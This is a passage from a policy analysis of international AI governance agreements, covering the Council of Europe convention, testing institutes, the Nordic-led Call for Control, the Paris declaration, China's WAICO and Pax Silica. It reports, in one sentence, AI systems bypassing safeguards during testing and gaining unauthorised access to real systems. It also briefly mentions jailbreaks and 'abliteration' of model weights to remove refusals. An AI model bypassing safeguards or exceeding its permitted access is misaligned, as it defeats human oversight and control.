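The Council of Europe, which also produced the Budapest cybercrime convention, may have had the same experience with the United States over its AI treaty as the seabed members did. European governments and middle powers also lead or help lead three looser arrangements: a network of state testing institutes and two declarations from the autumn of 2026. The declarations show which governments can influence an agenda, but neither creates a legal duty, so they cannot yet show whether early joiners win exemptions or face gentler enforcement.

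### A treaty that lets states choose how to treat companies

The Council of Europe's 46 members, the European Union and eleven outside governments negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence between 2022 and 2024. The eleven were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. As observers, they could propose and debate wording. The Council's ministers adopted the text in May 2024.

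Under the convention, a state must make sure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also assess risks throughout a system's life, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and consider whether to ban some uses. The convention sets no computing threshold, does not single out frontier models and does not require developers to test models before release.

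Negotiators argued hardest over how to treat private companies. Early drafts treated them much like public bodies. The United States, supported by Britain and Canada among others, wanted the convention to cover only the public sector unless a state chose to go further. The European Commission resisted, since the EU's AI Act already regulated companies. Under the compromise, every state must address the risks from private companies but can decide how. When it joins, it declares whether it will apply the convention's duties to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change that declaration at any time. A government without an AI law could argue that a voluntary code is enough.

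The convention also lets a state exempt activities that protect its national security, provided they respect international law, and it excludes national defence entirely. This exemption is harder to attribute to the outside governments. The United States wanted it, but so did several European governments, including France, that had fought for a similar exclusion in the AI Act. The Council of Europe's statute also excludes defence matters from its remit.

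A third exemption, which may matter more for safety, covers research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention therefore does not apply to most of what happens inside a laboratory before a model's release.

The private-sector option is the best evidence in these agreements that a state can win an exemption by taking part in the drafting. The convention prohibits reservations, apart from one for federal states, so a government that wanted lighter duties had to negotiate them into the text. But the option is open to every party, so a country that joins in 2035 can make the same declaration as one that argued for the option in 2023. Finland and Austria similarly got the nuclear inspection limits that West Germany had held out for.

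### Who can join the convention, and what ratifying early offers

As with the Budapest Convention, the eleven outside governments that took part in the drafting can sign whenever they like, while any other non-European state needs an invitation, which it can obtain only once the treaty is in force. South Korea, Singapore, India and Brazil did not take part and would need an invitation, as would the late observers, Cameroon and Ghana.

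Ten parties signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI when it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, Britain, Israel, the United States and the European Union. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, Switzerland in March and Ukraine in May. Switzerland waited about six months even though a Swiss official had chaired the negotiations. A year after the convention opened, no signatory had ratified it.

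The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. This threshold gives almost no government leverage. The EU signed for its 27 countries, none of which signed separately in the first year. If they continue to leave ratification to the EU, the three ratifications must come from the Council's other nineteen members, but any three will do, and a small state such as Andorra counts as much as Britain. If a government delayed in the hope of an inducement, others could ratify in its place, as they could have if Iceland had delayed ratifying the Kyoto Protocol.

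Ratifying early gives a state one modest advantage, a veto over the rules of procedure for the parties' meetings. The parties must agree on those rules by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The meetings matter because the convention provides for no international inspectors or penalties, and each state reports on its own performance and sets up its own oversight body.

The United States signed four months before President Biden left office, and the next administration had very different views. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. If the United States never ratifies, the other parties will be left with a looser text that they accepted partly to accommodate it.

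### The network of testing institutes

Governments that could already test AI models found it easier to work together, because they were not asking one another to accept any rules. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement agreeing to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as its first chair. The other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy had signed it but were not founding members of the network.

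The network has no power over companies. Its members work on how to test AI models, and the result of a test depends heavily on the method. An institute has to decide which questions to put to a model, in which languages, how many attempts to allow, what to count as a failure, and whether people or another AI model will grade the answers. Two institutes that make different choices can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. If a later treaty requires models to pass an evaluation, the governments that settled these details will have decided much of what the treaty means.

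In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's openly available models. Singapore then led a larger exercise, in which several members translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether models behaved as safely in ten languages as in English. They found that safeguards were often weaker in languages other than English, and that people still needed to check the automatic graders. In 2025 the members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

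Singapore is probably the clearest example of a middle power gaining influence by joining an AI arrangement at the start. It has about six million people, yet it has led tests that larger members then carried out. But it had also offered staff and a specific problem to work on, and a founder that only attended meetings would not have gained as much. Kenya's early membership may explain why Kiswahili was one of the ten languages, but Telugu and Farsi were also included even though neither India nor Iran was a founding member.

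In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The American and British governments had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The new name omits it too, which suggests that the founders with the greatest capacity for testing can still persuade the others to follow them, at least on presentation.

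### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The first of the two declarations came from governments that mostly have no frontier company of their own. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published an appeal for stronger control over the most advanced models. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites recent cases in which AI systems bypassed safeguards during testing and gained access to real systems without permission. It makes three demands, each addressed to a different group.

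Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before a model is deployed. Independent evaluators should have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

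The third demand is the most ambitious, but "explore" commits a government to very little. A state could sign, take part in a study and conclude that the world needs no new institution. The Call also does not specify where a capability threshold would lie, who would decide that a model had crossed it, or what the assembled states could then do.

Press reports differ on how many countries signed. The official list of 21 September has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission.

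| Region | Countries on the official list of 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain, Türkiye |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia-Pacific and North America | Australia, Canada, Singapore |

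A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The most likely explanation is that Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries, including the Commission's president as a leader but not adding a country for her.

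Stanciuc points out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline. Sweden and Lithuania had not signed either, although most of their Nordic and Baltic neighbours had. The signatories control large markets and some important suppliers, such as the Dutch maker of advanced lithography machines, but few of the companies that the first demand addresses.

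The Call remains open for other leaders to endorse. A government that signs next year will have the same standing as Kenya or Spain, since there are no seats, votes or funds to distribute. It will have missed only the chance to influence the wording, and most of the first signatories may have had little influence themselves. The promise of access for "countries across all regions" would appeal to Kenya and South Africa. They may have asked for it, or Norway and Finland may have written it to attract them, and the published text does not show which.

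Norway and Finland have done most of the follow-up work since the Call. On 28 October they issued a joint statement on how to follow it up, according to the news listing of the Office of the Prime Minister of Norway. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). In late November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to create a global framework for AI safety within a year, as Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026) reports. This is close to the third demand, with a deadline added. But Guterres had argued for international oversight of AI for years, so the Call may have strengthened his existing position more than it gave him a new idea.

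Signing the Call has not obviously narrowed states' other options. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all signed it, and in November they also signed a declaration by the US-led supply-chain pact, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

### The Paris text of 9 November

Seven weeks after the Call, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on a second declaration. Companies were among the signatories this time, so they made promises of their own rather than only being told what to do, as they had been in the Call.

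The signatories made three main commitments. They would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and publish non-sensitive findings in a shared public repository. Developers would meet safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, disclose known risks and install ways to shut their models down. Governments, researchers and companies would share information about serious incidents and early signs of harm.

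The shutdown commitment is the most concrete. Developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", and this applies to training and internal use as well as to products on sale, so it covers the stage of development that the Council of Europe's convention mostly leaves out. The words "within their control" limit the promise considerably. Several signatories, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, publish the weights of some models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone has downloaded. The companies could hardly have promised to do so, but as a result the commitment requires least of the developers whose models spread most freely. The signatories also acknowledge a related danger, "abliteration", in which a user edits a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

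As with the Call, the published lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society backers, and says the list is still open. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, lists nine states: the same six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. It lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. It omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, the tenth company on the Canadian list.

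*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the United States did not sign the declaration, and neither did China, Google or Meta. It also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration for lacking teeth.

CeSIA has a good case. Stanciuc notes that the declaration contains no shared risk limits, so two companies could run the same evaluation, get the same alarming result and make different decisions without breaking any promise. It also gives no one the job of checking compliance. Companies promise to meet standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", so the promise is only as strict as the national rules behind it and adds little where a government has no binding rules on frontier models. Campaigners had wanted governments to agree on strongly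 enforced red lines for AI by the end of 2026, and the Paris text falls far short of that.

If the text had included enforceable limits, fewer companies would probably have signed it, and perhaps none of the largest. Public promises can also be useful before anyone enforces them. A regulator that later writes a rule on shutdown mechanisms can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed to install them. It is unclear whether any government will do this.

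### Whose wording carried over

The Paris text cites the Call for Control by name, at the end of a list of earlier efforts that includes company commitments made in Seoul and the G7 meeting at Évian. Leaders at Évian had included executives of frontier AI companies in their own meeting that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Citing an earlier effort is easy, so comparing the two texts' clauses is a better guide to what Norway and Finland achieved.

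| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris text, November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Evaluators | Qualified and independent, with enough access to assess risks | Qualified and independent, in line with "existing practices and arrangements" |
| Standards | Governments and regional organisations coordinate common standards | A common framework with shared technical standards and published results |
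| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | Common classification and timely sharing, whose value the signatories "recognize" |
| Access for all regions | Countries get scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation | Existing networks can make methods and results more accessible |
| New international body | Explore one that sets standards, enables verification and convenes states | None, though signatories will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" on incidents would help |
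| Shutdown | A general principle of human control | Fail-safe mechanisms, including during training |
| Liability and whistleblowers | Nothing | Clearer responsibility for large-scale damage, and confidential channels for staff |

The Paris text keeps the Call's second demand most fully, covering both common standards and incident reporting in more detail than the Call did. It omits the main part of the first demand, that testing before deployment be mandatory, and also the promise of sufficient access for evaluators. It keeps almost nothing of the third demand, since it includes no institution and no capability thresholds.

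Similar wording does not prove that the Paris drafters copied from the Call. Independent evaluation and common standards had been staples of AI declarations since at least 2023, and both texts could have taken them from a common source. The phrase about regions is better evidence. The Call refers to access for "countries across all regions", and the Paris text refers to methods "accessible to countries across different regions". Such wording is less common in declarations about frontier models, and a Norwegian or Finnish official could plausibly have suggested it. The Paris version is still weaker, because the Call asks governments to ensure access to expertise, while the Paris signatories recognise that existing networks can help.

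In the French and Dutch versions of Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version leaves out "verification". The wording seems to have been unsettled even on the day, perhaps because of a late argument, though an office may just have posted an earlier draft. The difference matters a little because this is the only place where the Paris text takes up the Call's interest in verification, and even there it creates no duty to verify anything.

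The companies' presence probably explains much of the softening. Norway and Finland could demand mandatory testing in September because no company had to agree. In November, OpenAI, Microsoft and the other companies were signing too, and phrases such as "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" look as if their lawyers wrote them. But four governments that had not joined the Call (France, Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain) also signed in Paris, and any of them may have preferred looser terms. France also had an advantage as host, because the host of a meeting usually prepares the draft.

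### What the early signatories have to show for it

Five of the nine Paris governments had signed the Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The other fifteen Call countries, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, are not on the Dutch list, so the September ideas reached Paris with only a quarter of the countries that had endorsed them. This suggests that signing the Call brought little influence by itself, and that most of its effect came from the two governments that wrote it and kept promoting it.

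No early signatory of either declaration has visibly obtained money, technology or special treatment. Bahrain's foreign minister, for example, signed the Call at the start, and Bahrain was one of the first six states on the Paris list. Bahrain appears in both documents as an equal of much larger countries, which has some value for a small state's diplomats. But Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain missed both the Call and the first Paris list, and they appear on the Dutch list on the same terms.

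Early membership may turn out to matter in the network of testing institutes. The Paris signatories recognised that the network could help make evaluation methods comparable. If they build their common framework on its work, they will be using methods that its founders developed. Canada, France, Japan and Britain were founders, and Finland and the Netherlands were represented through the EU. Norway, which was not a founder, helped write the appeal for common standards, but other governments had a two-year start on the tests that would put those standards into practice.

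Britain is the most striking example of a government that has lost nothing by staying out. It refused to sign the statement of the February 2025 Paris summit, which dozens of countries had accepted, citing concerns about national security and "global governance", the BBC reported. It was absent from the Call in September 2026, then signed in Paris in November. By then its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain plans to take international AI standards to the group in 2027. Its two refusals have not stopped it from seeking a drafting role. Few middle powers could count on the same welcome, because Britain has one of the world's most experienced testing institutes and will be chairing the meeting.

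## AI agreements led by China and the United States

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026, is due to have members, a budget and votes, so when a state joins could affect its legal position. The Call for Control and the Paris text have signatories but none of these. The United States leads Pax Silica, a looser pact on AI supply chains. The two powers have also begun to deal directly with each other over AI, which could settle some matters before other governments have a say.

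### China's organisation and its 38 founders

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at a Shanghai conference in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes them all as founding members. They included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no EU country or large Western economy.

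Eight more countries signed two weeks later. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Dominica signed on 30 July and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam the next day. 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) reports that the total had reached 38 by November and that China's foreign ministry counted all 38 as founding members, so a state could miss the ceremony and still be called a founder.

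It is unclear how much WAICO's founders other than China contributed to the agreement's text. Two days after the ceremony, Hárs (2026) wrote in *WAICO emerges* that the agreement was not yet public, although the states invited in the first round had received it. Those states may have asked for changes, but Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes WAICO as a project "devised and so far executed by one state". Japan and Canada spent two years negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention, and they probably had more influence over its text than most of WAICO's founders had over the WAICO agreement.

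### What the agreement provides

According to Magliveras's article-by-article review of the agreement, WAICO's purpose is to widen access to AI, expand cooperation and address risks, in civilian uses only. Its tasks include training, matching countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, and coordinating rules and technical standards. Magliveras mentions no duty to test models before release and no inspections. The obligations seem light, so a government gives up little by joining early, but it also gets little assurance about how other members will behave.

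A Council makes decisions, and every member appears to have a seat on it. Two thirds of the members must be present. They try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a decision needs two thirds of those present and voting. Magliveras describes no veto for China and no reserved seats or lower fees for founders. By contrast, a rule written in 1956 still guarantees India a place on the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

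The agreement is open to all states, but the Council must approve applications. Countries that signed before it takes effect presumably need only ratify it. If so, the main legal advantage of having signed is that a government does not need existing members' permission to join later. Observer status may be an alternative for some outsiders. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, the Council can grant it to any non-member state.

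A member can leave with at least a year's notice, but must still pay what it owes. The Council sets each member's annual contribution based on the Universal Postal Union's payment classes, and may adjust it for the country's level of development. It can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, provided that this does not distort WAICO's aims.

### The first three members

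WAICO's agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), making China the first country to do so. Ratification by any two of the other 37 founders would bring it into force, so no single country can delay it to win a concession, as Russia did with the Kyoto Protocol.

The low threshold gives the next two countries to ratify unusual formal power, because they and China would make up the whole Council until others joined. The table shows how many votes a decision would need as membership grew, assuming every member present votes.

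| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes needed at the smallest valid meeting | Votes needed if everyone attends | Votes that can block if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras gives slightly lower figures for two of these cases. Magliveras puts the smallest winning vote in a 29-member Council at 13, but that is less than two thirds of the 20 members who must attend. Magliveras also warns that a single vote could carry a decision in a three-member Council. That could happen only if every other member present abstained and the Council followed the common practice of not counting abstentions as votes. Otherwise at least two members would have to agree.

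In a Council of three, the other two members could outvote China, but they are unlikely to try. China is the host and sponsor, and a small country that hopes for Chinese training and technology has little reason to start by outvoting it. More realistically, the two would gain a say in the Council's first decisions, since it still has to adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations, set the scale of contributions and choose a chair.

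Some of those decisions could last. Suppose three members adopted a scale of contributions and the other 35 founders then ratified. With everyone present, replacing the scale would take 26 votes, so 13 members who liked it could keep it. The second and third members might therefore influence what 35 others pay. This advantage depends on how soon the Council meets and how quickly other countries ratify. If twenty ratifications arrived together, as Magliveras thinks the organisers would prefer, being third would give a country very little advantage.

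### South-East Asia's staggered signatures

The countries of ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional group, are useful to compare because they received broadly the same offer and responded at different times. Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar signed on 16 July, and Vietnam and Brunei signed on 31 July. Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines and Timor-Leste were not on SESEC's list of 37 signatories in early August.

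Vietnam and Brunei do not seem to have lost anything by waiting fifteen days. They missed the ceremony, which the UN Secretary-General attended, but they have the same title as Indonesia and, according to Magliveras, would have the same vote. There was no Council in July to make decisions without them. Russia, by contrast, ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention after it had taken effect, when other members were already making decisions.

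Waiting may have helped Vietnam and Brunei a little, since they could see which neighbours had signed. But neither is known to have obtained a concession, and two weeks would have been very little time to negotiate one. They may just have needed longer to get approval at home.

The position of the other four is harder to judge. Hao (2026), in *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*, attributes the region's different choices to development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partnerships, and sees no clear split between Chinese and American camps. Hárs suggests that the Philippines stayed away because of its dispute with China in the South China Sea, but finds Thailand's absence puzzling given its very good relations with China.

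Singapore needs what WAICO offers less than most of its neighbours do. It already leads joint testing exercises in the network of AI institutes, so it has another way to influence technical standards. WAICO had held no votes by early August, so Singapore had not missed any by staying out. Staying out could begin to matter once the agreement takes effect, because Singapore would then need the Council's approval to join, and members might already have settled the budget and started work on standards. China has said that it wants more countries to join, so a refusal seems unlikely.

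Hárs attributes India's absence to Pakistan's joining and to India's tendency to look to European regulation as a model. If the Council's ordinary voting rule applies to new applications, Pakistan could prevent consensus on a later Indian application but could not block it alone. With all 38 founders present, Pakistan would need twelve others to vote with it. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, China can keep India out on its own.

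### What members may receive

WAICO attracts most of its members by offering access to technology. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of specialist comments, reports that President Xi Jinping promised AI training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI weather-warning system. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks WAICO so far looks mostly like a container for activities China already carries out with individual countries.

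If Blablová is right, non-member countries may not lose much. China could keep training their officials, and it would have commercial and diplomatic reasons to do so. The most useful technology may be even harder to reserve for members. In the same collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero describes how Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release their models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and adapt. García Herrero sees this as a strategy for rapid adoption abroad. A company in Bangkok or Manila can therefore use the models whether or not its government has signed an agreement.

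China could more easily restrict places on training courses, shared projects and the matching service, but it is too early to know whether it will. Until it does, governments have no strong material reason to join early.

Influence over standards could be a better reason to join, although China may influence members more than they influence China. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that institutions change what governments regard as good practice by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks. He expects WAICO to normalise China's approach, which favours state control of information, and expects members to promote it in other forums. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European organisations, leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards. Most members have limited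 technical capacity, so they would find it hard to propose an alternative to a Chinese draft, and their votes would be of little use if they could not assess it.

Members that do have the expertise could press for stricter testing of Chinese models while the Council is choosing its first projects. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. WAICO's members are likely to use those models heavily, and pressing for stricter testing might make the models safer for their own citizens and for everyone else who downloads them.

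Magliveras suggests that WAICO might eventually adopt binding principles or guidelines without negotiating another treaty. Membership would then carry more risk, because two thirds of the members might be able to bind the rest. A country that disagreed could leave, but only after a year. This is speculation for now, and when China ratified, WAICO still needed two more members to come into existence.

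### Belonging to more than one group

Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa signed WAICO's agreement in July and backed the Nordic-led Call for Control in September. Georgia had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention almost two years before signing WAICO's agreement. Kenya also helped found the network of testing institutes, where it works with the United States, Britain and Japan. None of these groups has so far required its members to stay out of the others.

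Hárs writes that Ethiopia and Kenya, which owe China a lot for infrastructure, had little choice but to sign. Debt may have influenced Kenya's decision, but it did not stop Kenya from signing a European appeal for stronger controls two months later. By joining both, Kenya has kept access to two sets of partners, though it has to send its few AI specialists to more meetings.

The WAICO agreement and the Call were easy to combine because WAICO offers help with using AI, while the Call asks governments to explore tighter control of the most advanced models. Conflict is more likely if both groups write technical standards for the same systems, or if one of the great powers insists that its partners choose between them.

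### Pax Silica and the order of entry

The United States launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration alongside the United States. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026, and India in February.

The declaration covers the supply chain behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its signatories agree to make that chain more secure and to protect sensitive technology from unwanted foreign access or control. It is not legally binding and contains little about how developers should test models, so it concerns economic security more than AI safety. It is relevant to safety agreements because its signatories include many of the countries that would need to take part in any serious control of AI hardware.

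Being left out in December was politically embarrassing for India at first, and opposition politicians criticised the government for it. India signed within about ten weeks, shortly after announcing a trade deal with the United States, so better relations probably explain its entry more than any bargaining over the declaration. As with most declarations, a latecomer could accept the existing text without penalty. It could not have changed that text, but founders may also have had little influence over a document that the United States had initiated.

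The Netherlands, whose lithography machines are essential to chipmakers, attended the December meeting but did not sign the declaration there. A country with such an asset can expect an invitation to remain open, while other countries depend more on Washington's goodwill when they apply.

Pax Silica has continued to add commitments. In November 2026 Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed its San Francisco Declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology. Two of the three were among Pax Silica's first signatories the previous December. The third joined a month later, which apparently did not affect its ability to sign the declaration. A state that had joined by then could at least discuss the new commitments as a participant rather than read them afterwards.

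None of the Pax Silica countries named here appears on SESEC's August list of WAICO members. That may simply reflect their own interests, since Japan and Australia were never likely to join an organisation in Shanghai. But the draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August, which warned against "duplicative initiatives", suggests that some American officials would like to stop countries from joining both groups. If Washington adopted such a rule, the early signatures of Indonesia and Malaysia in Shanghai might make a later American offer harder for them to accept. Singapore would have kept that option open by waiting, whether or not that was why it waited.

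### Nineteen days without two models

The United States showed in June 2026 that it can withhold AI models as well as chips. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force the American developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of one of its models at the government's request.

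Before this, a government could reasonably have assumed that anyone could buy the best commercial models. Access now looks more like a benefit that can be withheld. That would strengthen the case for joining an American-led agreement early, because even a short interruption could badly disrupt a country that had built its hospitals or tax offices around a model.

However, access is a reason to join only if members keep it when outsiders lose it. A political declaration such as Pax Silica cannot guarantee this, because partners could not enforce it against an American export order. A government joining mainly to secure its supply would want a specific written commitment, perhaps with a notice period before any suspension, and would have more leverage to ask for one before signing.

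Withholding access also has a downside for the United States. Blablová argues that rapid changes in American policy, including the controls on Anthropic's models, could make China seem the more reliable partner. The order came only five weeks before the signing in Shanghai, so it doesn't explain why China founded WAICO, but it was recent enough that delegates could have had it in mind. Open-weight models are also less vulnerable to this kind of interruption, because a government cannot recall a copy that someone has already downloaded. China could still stop its companies from releasing new models openly, so a country that relied on them would face a similar risk, though the effects would be slower.

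### What a deal between the two powers would leave to others

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a mechanism for AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Minimum guardrails" for AI were discussed in Shenzhen on 19 November. An incident mechanism can be useful even without shared rules, by giving each government a way to find out whether a dangerous event was an accident or an attack. Guardrails would go further if they limited what developers in both countries could do.

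Other governments would have no formal part in an AI agreement between China and the United States. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted changes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they needed other countries to sign it, but a deal that restrained only American and Chinese developers could take effect without anyone else's consent. Countries outside the deal would be safer if it worked, but they would have had no chance to negotiate its terms.

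Other states would have some influence over whether an agreement between China and the United States worked. If the two countries limited the computing power used to train a model, they would need to know where advanced chips were and what their owners were doing with them. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply equipment and components for those chips and could help to track them. A developer might try to avoid the limit by training its model in a third country. Governments that host large data centres, such as those of the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, could decide whether to apply the same limit. Each of these states would have a reason to ask for something in return, such as access to test results or a place in the body that interpreted the rules.

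The incident mechanism would leave a similar gap. An AI system developed in California or Hangzhou could cause its first serious harm in Nairobi or Jakarta. The United States and China might learn of it late unless they arranged to receive reports from other countries, and the affected country might not learn what the developer knew. Other governments could propose a common report format and a right to be told about incidents on their territory. Some of this work has begun in the Call for Control and the Paris text, which both deal with incident reporting.

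If China and the United States agreed only on minimum standards, the European Union could still require more from companies that wanted to sell there, and an institute in Singapore or London could still publish tougher tests. Those standards would probably still influence such decisions, because companies would cite them as evidence that stricter rules were unnecessary.

Other governments would find it much harder to change a threshold or date that protected the two powers' lead. If a deal let existing developers keep models above a certain level but required everyone else to get permission before building one, it would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off of 1 January 1967, and Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping would be justified. A country whose companies were still below the level would need to object before Washington and Beijing settled the date, because joining later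 could not give it a model that it had not built in time.

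## The arguments for joining early, for holding out and for doing neither

Researchers and policy institutes disagree about what middle powers should do before the United States and China agree on limits for frontier AI. One proposal is for them to form a bloc first, and another is for them to join a deal led by the two superpowers. Some writers think governments should bargain for access before accepting any limits, or stop trying to influence frontier AI.

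### A bloc that starts without the superpowers

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have the most ambitious plan for joining early. They propose a binding agreement among middle powers to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task).

One argument for joining early is that the alternative is poor. A middle power that cannot win the AI race can ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower keeps control of the AI it builds and still respects its ally afterwards. The ally has little influence over either. A government that accepts this has reason to act while both superpowers still depend on trade with other countries.

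Members of the bloc would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of outsiders' AI services. If a state continued dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally economic isolation, on a schedule agreed in advance. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The plan limits the burden on the first joiners by delaying their duties. The agreement takes effect only when its signatories have at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population, so no state has to cut off trade with outsiders when only two or three others have joined. As more states join, outsiders lose more trade. The organisations hope for a tipping point at which even a superpower would rather join than be isolated while its rival is a member.

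The population condition is the harder one to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada produce more than a quarter of world output but have only about 9 percent of the world's people. Adding India alone could take them past 20 percent. Without India or China, they would need several other large countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. A rule meant to protect early joiners would therefore give populous countries a reason to wait and demand something in return for joining. The rule also does not depend on what each country supplies. The EU and India would probably meet both conditions by themselves, while Japan and South Korea went on selling chipmaking materials and memory to American companies.

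American pressure is a more serious problem. Brookings expects Washington to react even to a much milder coalition. Washington could attach licence conditions to advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security ties to discourage members, or impose tariffs on national security grounds under Section 232. It could also apply this pressure to one member at a time and lift it for whichever left first.

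Suppose each member gains 5 from the bloc's success and loses 3 to American retaliation, for a net gain of 2. If Washington offers one member an end to the retaliation and a reward of 1, that member gets 6 by leaving, provided the others carry on. To deter it from leaving, the bloc would have to threaten a penalty of more than 4, and the remaining members would have to impose it while under pressure themselves. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* calls the plan an all-in strategy with "no off-ramps" and great rewards for defection.

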